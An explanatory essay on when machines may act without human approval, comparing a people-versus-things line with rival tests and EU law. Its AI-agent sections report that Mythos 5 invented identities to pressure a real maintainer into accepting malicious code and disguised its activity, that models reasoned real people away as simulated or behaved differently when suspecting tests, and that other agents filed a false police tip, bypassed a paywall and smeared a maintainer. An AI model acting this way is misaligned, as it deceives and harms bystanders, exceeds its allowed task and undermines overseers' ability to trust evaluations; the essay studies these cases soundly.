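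In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent in October's election. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. After the electoral court ordered equal treatment, Meta listed 17 measures it was taking, including having a person review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The promise shows that Meta can arrange quick human review for a few important accounts, but the man with lung cancer had to wait 12 days.

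## AI agents given technical tasks that act on people

AI agents built on large language models can run code, browse websites, open accounts and write emails. They have far more options than moderation filters, trading programs or missile batteries, whose possible actions engineers decided in advance. A moderation filter can remove a post or suspend an account, but it can't call the user and persuade her to delete the post. If someone gives an AI agent a purely technical task and a person is in the way, the agent could finish the task by persuading or deceiving that person. The case for letting machines act alone on things assumes that a system given a technical task will act only on things, which may be false for these agents.

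### A cybersecurity test that reached strangers

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave several models a hacking exercise. Each model had to break into a small simulated network and retrieve a protected file. AISI had built the network for the exercise, so the task was directed almost entirely at things rather than people.

In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 failed to get in by the permitted routes, then tried to add harmful code to a public software project whose developers had no connection to the test. The code needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity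 to look harmless.

The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who had safely examined some of the code warned that it was malicious. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant. The plan could work only if the maintainer gave in, so under the doctrine of double effect the deception would count as a means, not a side effect.

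The conditions of the test made this behaviour more likely:

- AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking on public models.
- In some runs the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. This made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible", in Anthropic's words.
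- Nobody had specifically told the models not to deceive people.
- Nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and a general security alert exposed it on 28 July.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, acted outside the test in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued came from a single sustained effort by Mythos 5. The faulty instructions can't fully explain these actions, because in some runs the agent went outside the test even though it had the information to solve the task properly.

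AISI asked a model to break into a network, and the model found the person by itself. The exercise may reveal little about an agent that tidies spreadsheets, though, since a model asked to break in already has some reason to deceive.

### Telling the model that the maintainer was real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked them only because it took them for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet.

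On long tasks, a model's record of its work outgrows its memory, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

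When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered both questions correctly but kept attacking or preparing to attack. When given all 16, it did so in all 25 replays. The information clearly wasn't enough to stop it, although with only 25 replays the true rate could be as low as about 89%.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it continued the attack in three of 25 replays. The prohibition therefore did much more to stop the attack than the facts about the victim did. A 12% failure rate is still alarming for such a simple order. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

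When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often said no for bad reasons. In about 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. In 12% it took dates in 2026 as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although 2026 was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning but say their evidence is indirect.

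This is a serious problem for the rule claim. If a company tells an agent that it may act freely on things but must leave people alone, the agent has to decide which is which, and Mythos 5 tended to classify a person as a thing when the person was in its way. Under Canning's rule, somebody could describe a shot at a soldier as a shot at his rifle, but here the AI came up with the convenient description itself.

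Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own replays. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the run. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to people outside the test. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model had a kind of "momentum".

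In these results, one mention of harm did what AISI's 16 clarifications could not. This may be because AISI's clarifications came when the model was about to submit the code, while Anthropic's most effective edit came before the attack and put the concern into the model's own reasoning. The teams changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the timing or the wording mattered more.

### Results for other models

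Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model was given a hacking task and could try to reach its target through software belonging to uninvolved strangers. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to these strangers and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
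|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so despite its zero, it might behave worse where one was easy. Opus 4.8's zero may be too low, since the model ran out of memory in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% may be a poor guide to how it would treat real strangers.

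In Anthropic's own replays, its newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, much less often than Mythos 5. In 2% of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct. The newer models did so far more often, so AISI's researchers can't say whether they are better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

The problem may be growing. Anthropic's internal measurements suggest that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and complains that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint seems justified, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get excellent test results.

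Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Anthropic called the incident "a serious failure of alignment" and the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had never seen a model aim this kind of deception at real people, in earlier incidents or in its internal tests. It judged the overreach somewhat less severe than in another recent case because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first.

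Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its publicly released model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is plausible for such a blatant attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

Incidents this serious seem to be rare. In a separate investigation, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about, all from hacking tests, and nothing else as severe.

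### A false tip and a rejected contribution

Agents have also acted on people without trying to break into anything. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

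Although the model acted directly only on a web form, it could still affect people. The form exists so that detectives will read it, and a false tip can waste their time or bring suspicion on an innocent person. Not all overreach involves people this way. Bot Mutiny also mentions a case in which Claude bypassed a paywall to collect total vote counts in Georgia for a statistics project. That broke a restriction too, but Anthropic says the model saw no individual voter's records.

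The best-known case outside a laboratory concerns matplotlib, a free library that scientists use to draw charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to the project. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work on its owner's behalf with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent then published an article attacking him personally. Anthropic describes the article as an attempt "to coerce him into reversing the decision", although it could also have been simple retaliation.

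Shambaugh later published what the agent's owner had told him. The owner described the project as an experiment in contributing to scientific software, and denied having told the agent to write the attack or having read it before it appeared. But the owner had also given the agent a written personality that encouraged it to push back and not stand down. The account is hard to check because the owner remains anonymous. If it is true, the agent chose whom to attack, acting on a temperament its owner had given it.

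Although MJ Rathbun's code was for drawing charts, its article attacked a maintainer's character. That attack was plainly person-directed under the definitions used here, since it targeted his reputation. It also weakens AISI's reassurance in August, about its own incident, that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". MJ Rathbun didn't try to plant harmful code, but it did pressure a maintainer in ordinary use, with no hacking task to suggest the idea.

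### AI that knows little about people

If an agent can manipulate people only because it understands them, one remedy is to build AI without that understanding. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more research on this approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They used "human model" to mean any representation inside an AI system of what people want or how they think and behave. Most safety research at the time relied on such models because it tried to teach machines what people value.

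Their most interesting argument is that people's approval is weaker evidence of a system's good work when the system can predict what they will approve. Suppose an AI designs a transit network for a new city and the planners like the result. Their approval is independent evidence that the design is good if the AI knows nothing about planners. But an AI that can predict what planners like may have produced a design that wins their approval whether or not it is good.

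Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and planners approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good. If the AI can make its bad designs attractive enough for planners to approve 80% of them, that chance falls to 53%. Testers' approval of a model is likewise weaker evidence that it is safe if the model recognises the test and knows what they are looking for.

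Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. They accepted that avoiding human models would be difficult.

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a more specific version of this idea, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and examine its inner workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The system could still be powerful but would be much less able to trick people. If a maintainer rejected its code, for example, it would have no concept of the maintainer's reputation as something that could be damaged.

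Hubinger saw problems with limiting a system to reasoning about engineering. The system could still build a second one that reasoned about people. The limited system would also be useless for many of the jobs that companies want AI to do, so a developer who chose it might lose out to competitors.

The greatest drawback of a system that knows little about people is that it can't tell what they value or whom its work will hurt. It could design an efficient power grid without knowing that one of the buildings is a hospital. People could include such facts in its instructions, but they would have to foresee every important one, and a missing fact could be fatal. The knowledge a system needs to anticipate its indirect effects on people is largely the same knowledge it would need to manipulate them.

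Mythos 5 shows that knowledge of people can make a system more dangerous without bringing much of the benefit. It used this knowledge to invent allies for its code, and it could say when asked that the attack would harm someone, but it attacked anyway. Opus 5.5 presumably has at least as much knowledge of people and didn't attack in the same replays, so such knowledge doesn't have to lead to an attack. It is uncertain whether Opus 5.5 would show the same restraint outside a test.

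Today's leading models are almost the opposite of STEM AI. Developers first train them to predict huge amounts of human writing, including novels, sales advice and arguments between strangers. Developers then usually train the models on people's judgements of their answers, which teaches them what people approve of. Even training only on computer code would expose them to human behaviour, because code comes with comments, bug reports and arguments over whose changes to accept. Narrow scientific systems are much closer to Hubinger's idea. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling people, but it can't repair a hospital's network.

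Limiting whom a model can reach is easier than limiting what it knows. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. A model on an isolated network can't write to a maintainer, but it can still write to the people who run the test, read its results and decide what it may do next.

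## Other places to draw the line

Britain's cybersecurity agency recommends tests such as reversibility and predictability for automated defences. The same tests could be used to decide how much autonomy to allow a weapon, a trading program or a social network.

### Six rival tests

The most obvious alternative is reversibility. If people can undo a machine's mistakes, they don't have to approve every action beforehand. But undoing an action doesn't undo the harm it did in the meantime. A hospital can reconnect a heart monitor in seconds, but that doesn't help a patient whose heart stopped while it was off. The test also counts against autonomous missile defence because a destroyed missile can't be put back together, even though destroying it is the aim. A better test would be whether people could repair the harm if the machine had picked the wrong target.

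Another test is whether someone affected can contest the action before it does serious harm. That person often has information the machine lacks. Mark, the father whom Google reported to the authorities, knew why he had photographed his son. But an appeal is useless to people who don't know what is happening or have no time to object, such as a driver approaching a mine. It also works badly when many people each lose very little, because a loss of a tenth of a cent per share is too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

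The line could instead depend on whether people are inside the target, near it or dependent on it. This would address the main weakness of the line between people and things. It would allow a machine to shoot down an empty drone over the sea, but not to destroy a transformer that supplies a waterworks. But it is hard to apply, because a camera may detect a driver but not a dialysis patient two miles away who needs the electricity. Somebody also depends on almost every useful object, so the test needs a threshold, and people will disagree about where to set it.

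The speed and spread of errors matter even if the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computers each day, so one fails per day on average. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million, and ambulances can nearly always go elsewhere. If all 100 run the same program, and it has a 1% chance each day of failing everywhere at once, the average is still one a day, but on one day in a hundred the ambulances have nowhere to go. But limiting the spread of errors doesn't help the victim of a single mistake. Speed can also protect people, as it did when Facebook blocked copies of the Christchurch video.

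People who agree to a risk have less reason to complain about it. A trader who borrows money to buy bitcoin accepts that the exchange may sell the bitcoin automatically. Consent means less if someone had no real choice, like a shopkeeper who accepts a platform's terms because all her customers use it. People harmed by second-order effects usually haven't consented, because an army or a company can't ask permission from people it doesn't know it will harm.

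Predictability matters because people can judge an action in advance only if they know roughly what the machine will do. But a predictable machine can still do terrible harm. An anti-vehicle mine is about as predictable as a weapon can be, yet the person who lays it can't know whether a tank or a school bus will set it off.

### Decisions about people in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation starts from the line between people and things, then adds rules about consent and contesting decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The article allows such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person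 has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, and can contest the result.

It doesn't cover everything that affects people. It presumably wouldn't apply to a program that left a whole street without heating by cutting off the gas in response to a pressure reading, because the program wouldn't be evaluating anyone's personal data.

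A company that calculates credit scores might seem to act on data and leave decisions about people to others. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took roughly this position in a case that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

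The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information. Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores if it qualifies for one of the exceptions.

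This seems a good answer to the objection that a machine isn't acting on people if it only produces a number or a label. Much the same applies to a filter that judges posts, if its removals lead almost automatically to bans. But the answer makes the line harder to check. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the Court relied on a factual finding about how banks used the score. If bank staff had often ignored the score, the same software might not have been making decisions, and an inspector who examined only the software couldn't have told the difference.

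The European Commission has since tried to loosen Article 22. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among member states dropped that change. The governments agreed their position on the wider data-protection reform on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the final text also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

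### The AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk systems in eight areas. Seven mostly involve judging people: biometrics, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The eighth covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

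Those components act on valves, signals and power lines. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory text, explains that the Act includes them because their failure may endanger life and health "at large scale". European lawmakers therefore relied mainly on the line between people and things, but made an exception for things that very many people depend on.

The exception is narrow. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on draft guidelines, classifies a pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk. It does not give that classification to a program that only monitors an electricity grid's network for cyber attacks, or to one that forecasts grid imbalances under a worker's supervision. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could disrupt the electricity supply, but sees no "direct link" between the system and the harm. Gillard's account of the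 law of war is stricter, because foreseeable harm counts however many steps separate it from the attack.

The Commission may add uses to the list if they are at least as risky as those already on it. The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* include most of the rival tests. The Commission must consider how easily people can reverse an outcome, how many people it could affect, whether they depend on it and can opt out, whether a human can override the system, and what redress the law provides. A right to claim damages doesn't count as redress, so a company can't cite it as evidence that its system is low-risk.

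Article 7 also rules out treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easy to reverse. This makes sense when a patient goes without a heart monitor. It may go too far when a platform removes a lawful post. The removal interferes with free expression, so it would not count as easy to reverse even if the platform restored the post a minute later.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so we have no evidence of how well the list works. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed the date for the uses on the list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published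 the first standard only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

### Six cases

The answers in this table are judgements about typical uses, and a different weapon or hospital could change several of them.

| Case | Aimed at | Can people repair a mistake? | Can they contest it in time? | Who is present or dependent? | How do errors spread? | Did those at risk consent? | Is it predictable? |
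|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting munition | Thing | No, if anyone dies | No | Usually the radar's operators | One strike per munition | No | Fairly, in a well-known area |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Thing | No | No | Nearly always people in the vehicle | Slowly, sometimes over years | No | The trigger is, the victim isn't |
| Isolating a hospital server | Thing | Usually, if staff act quickly | Yes, if staff can reach someone | Patients | Through a whole hospital in seconds | The hospital did, patients didn't | Mostly, with a fixed rule |
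| Trading algorithm | Thing | Partly, by cancelling trades | Rarely | Savers and borrowers | Through a market in seconds | Traders did, most savers barely | Alone it may be, among others less so |
| Removing a post | Thing | Yes, if a copy survives | Only afterwards | The author and sometimes witnesses | To millions of posts | Only by accepting the terms | More for known files than new ones |
| Closing an account | Person | Often, but slowly | Often not | The account's owner | To thousands of accounts | Only by accepting the terms | Less than matching a known file |

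The line between people and things permits the radar-hunting munition, but several of the tests count against it. The tests of consent and appeal are too broad, because an enemy soldier never consents to an attack and can't appeal against it, so they would also forbid using an ordinary rifle. It is more useful to ask whether people are near the radar and how well the commander knows the area. A munition released over open sea, where the only radars are on warships, is much easier to defend than one released near an airport.

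The tests give more sharply different results for the anti-vehicle mine. It passes a test that separates people from things but fails almost every other. It might also pass a test based only on how fast errors spread, because each mine explodes once and accidents may be years apart. Anyone who wants to restrict these mines needs a test that considers who uses the road.

The tests conflict in the case of the hospital server. Isolating it is easy to reverse, which favours autonomy, but patients may depend on it, which counts against autonomy. The answer probably depends on how long they can manage without it. Staff could list which servers a program may isolate by itself and which it must ask about first. It would need to ask before isolating a server that sends alarms from intensive care, but not one that stores training videos.

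A single trade usually does little harm, and professional traders choose to take the risk. Trading algorithms do worse on the tests that consider what happens when many programs react together, which an inspector can't learn by examining any one program. Requiring a person to approve each trade wouldn't solve this either. Trading halts address the danger better because they apply to the whole market.

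Automatic removal of most posts passes the reversibility test because the platform can restore them. Removing a video of a war crime fails the test if no copy remains, and the survivors who need the video may not know to appeal.

The line between people and things also forbids some actions that other tests would allow, such as locking a stolen account. Suppose a thief takes over a woman's account and asks her friends for money. Locking it immediately protects her and her friends, and she can get it back once she proves who she is. Permanently banning her for child exploitation would be far more serious, because if the ban was a mistake, an apology may not repair her reputation. Both actions are taken against a person, but only the ban clearly needs human approval first.

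### The case for a simple rule

Although the line between people and things leaves many awkward cases, a simple rule has practical advantages over a careful assessment of every factor. Engineers can build it into a design, for example by choosing a sensor that detects only radar signals. Inspectors can check some of those choices without knowing the owner's plans. Governments that distrust one another can also agree more easily on what may set off a mine than on whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

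Using several tests also gives people more chances to make excuses. Suppose a system really fails three of the six tests, and its owner has an even chance of persuading a regulator that it passed each one. If the system needs to pass only four tests, the owner has to win just one of the three arguments, which has an 87.5% chance of happening. If it must pass all six, the owner has to win all three, and the chance falls to 12.5%. The danger comes from letting a good result on one test make up for a bad result on another, not from the number of tests itself.

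The AI Act's history illustrates the worry. In the Commission's original draft, every system meant for a use on the list was high-risk. The Council and the European Parliament then added an exemption, now in the European Commission's *Article 6*. A company may decide that its system isn't high-risk if the system poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as doing only a narrow procedural task. In a statement published by Amnesty International (2023), campaign groups objected that companies subject to the law could now decide whether it applied to them. The European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators* later warned that companies could "unilaterally exempt themselves".

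In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies using the exemption no longer have to register their systems. The final 2026 deal kept the register but reduced the information companies must put in it, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*. The fear of abuse is reasonable, but nobody can yet say how common abuse will be, because the duties companies might want to avoid don't start until December 2027.

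Lawmakers also limited the exemption with a much simpler rule. A system on the list that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, is always high-risk. A company can't easily avoid high-risk status by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. The law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's draft guidelines as exempting only parts that are genuinely separable, do purely procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. The Court reasoned similarly about SCHUFA.

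### Systems that pass but still do harm

A simple rule is both useful and dangerous because a system that satisfies it looks safe. If a company only has to show that its program never acts on people, it has no reason to find out which patients depend on a server the program acts on. Anti-vehicle mines, which remain legal, are a long-standing example of a system that targets objects but can also harm people.

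The rule is also harder to apply to software than to mines. An inspector can press on a mine's fuse to see how much weight sets it off. For a credit score, the inspector would have to study how banks use it. Even an AI agent's own account of whether it is dealing with a person may be wrong, as when Mythos 5 called a real maintainer a "persona".

One way to keep the advantages of a simple rule is to use it as a first filter. A machine that acts on people would need a human decision for each action, except for a few urgent and easily corrected ones, such as locking a stolen account. A machine that acts on things would pass the filter but still have to meet further limits. The Red Cross's two-part proposal for weapons has this structure.

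The further limits could also be fairly simple. A weapon might be allowed to operate only in a set area for a set number of hours. A social network might let software remove posts but require a person to approve any strike against an account that could lead to a ban. A company might have to send each update to a few hundred computers before sending it to millions. The arithmetic about excuses suggests that a system should have to meet every limit that applies to it, so that a good safety record in one respect doesn't excuse danger in another.

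Even a simple limit involves a choice between harms. Suppose a hospital group lets its security program isolate 20 computers an hour before it must ask a person. If a faulty update makes all 10,000 computers look infected, the group loses 20 in the first hour instead of nearly all of them. But a real infection could reach 30 computers in 20 minutes, and it would keep spreading while the program waited for permission. A higher limit would contain more infections but allow bigger accidents. The group could reduce the problem by setting a high limit for office computers and a low one for those that patients depend on, if somebody keeps the list of which are which up to date.
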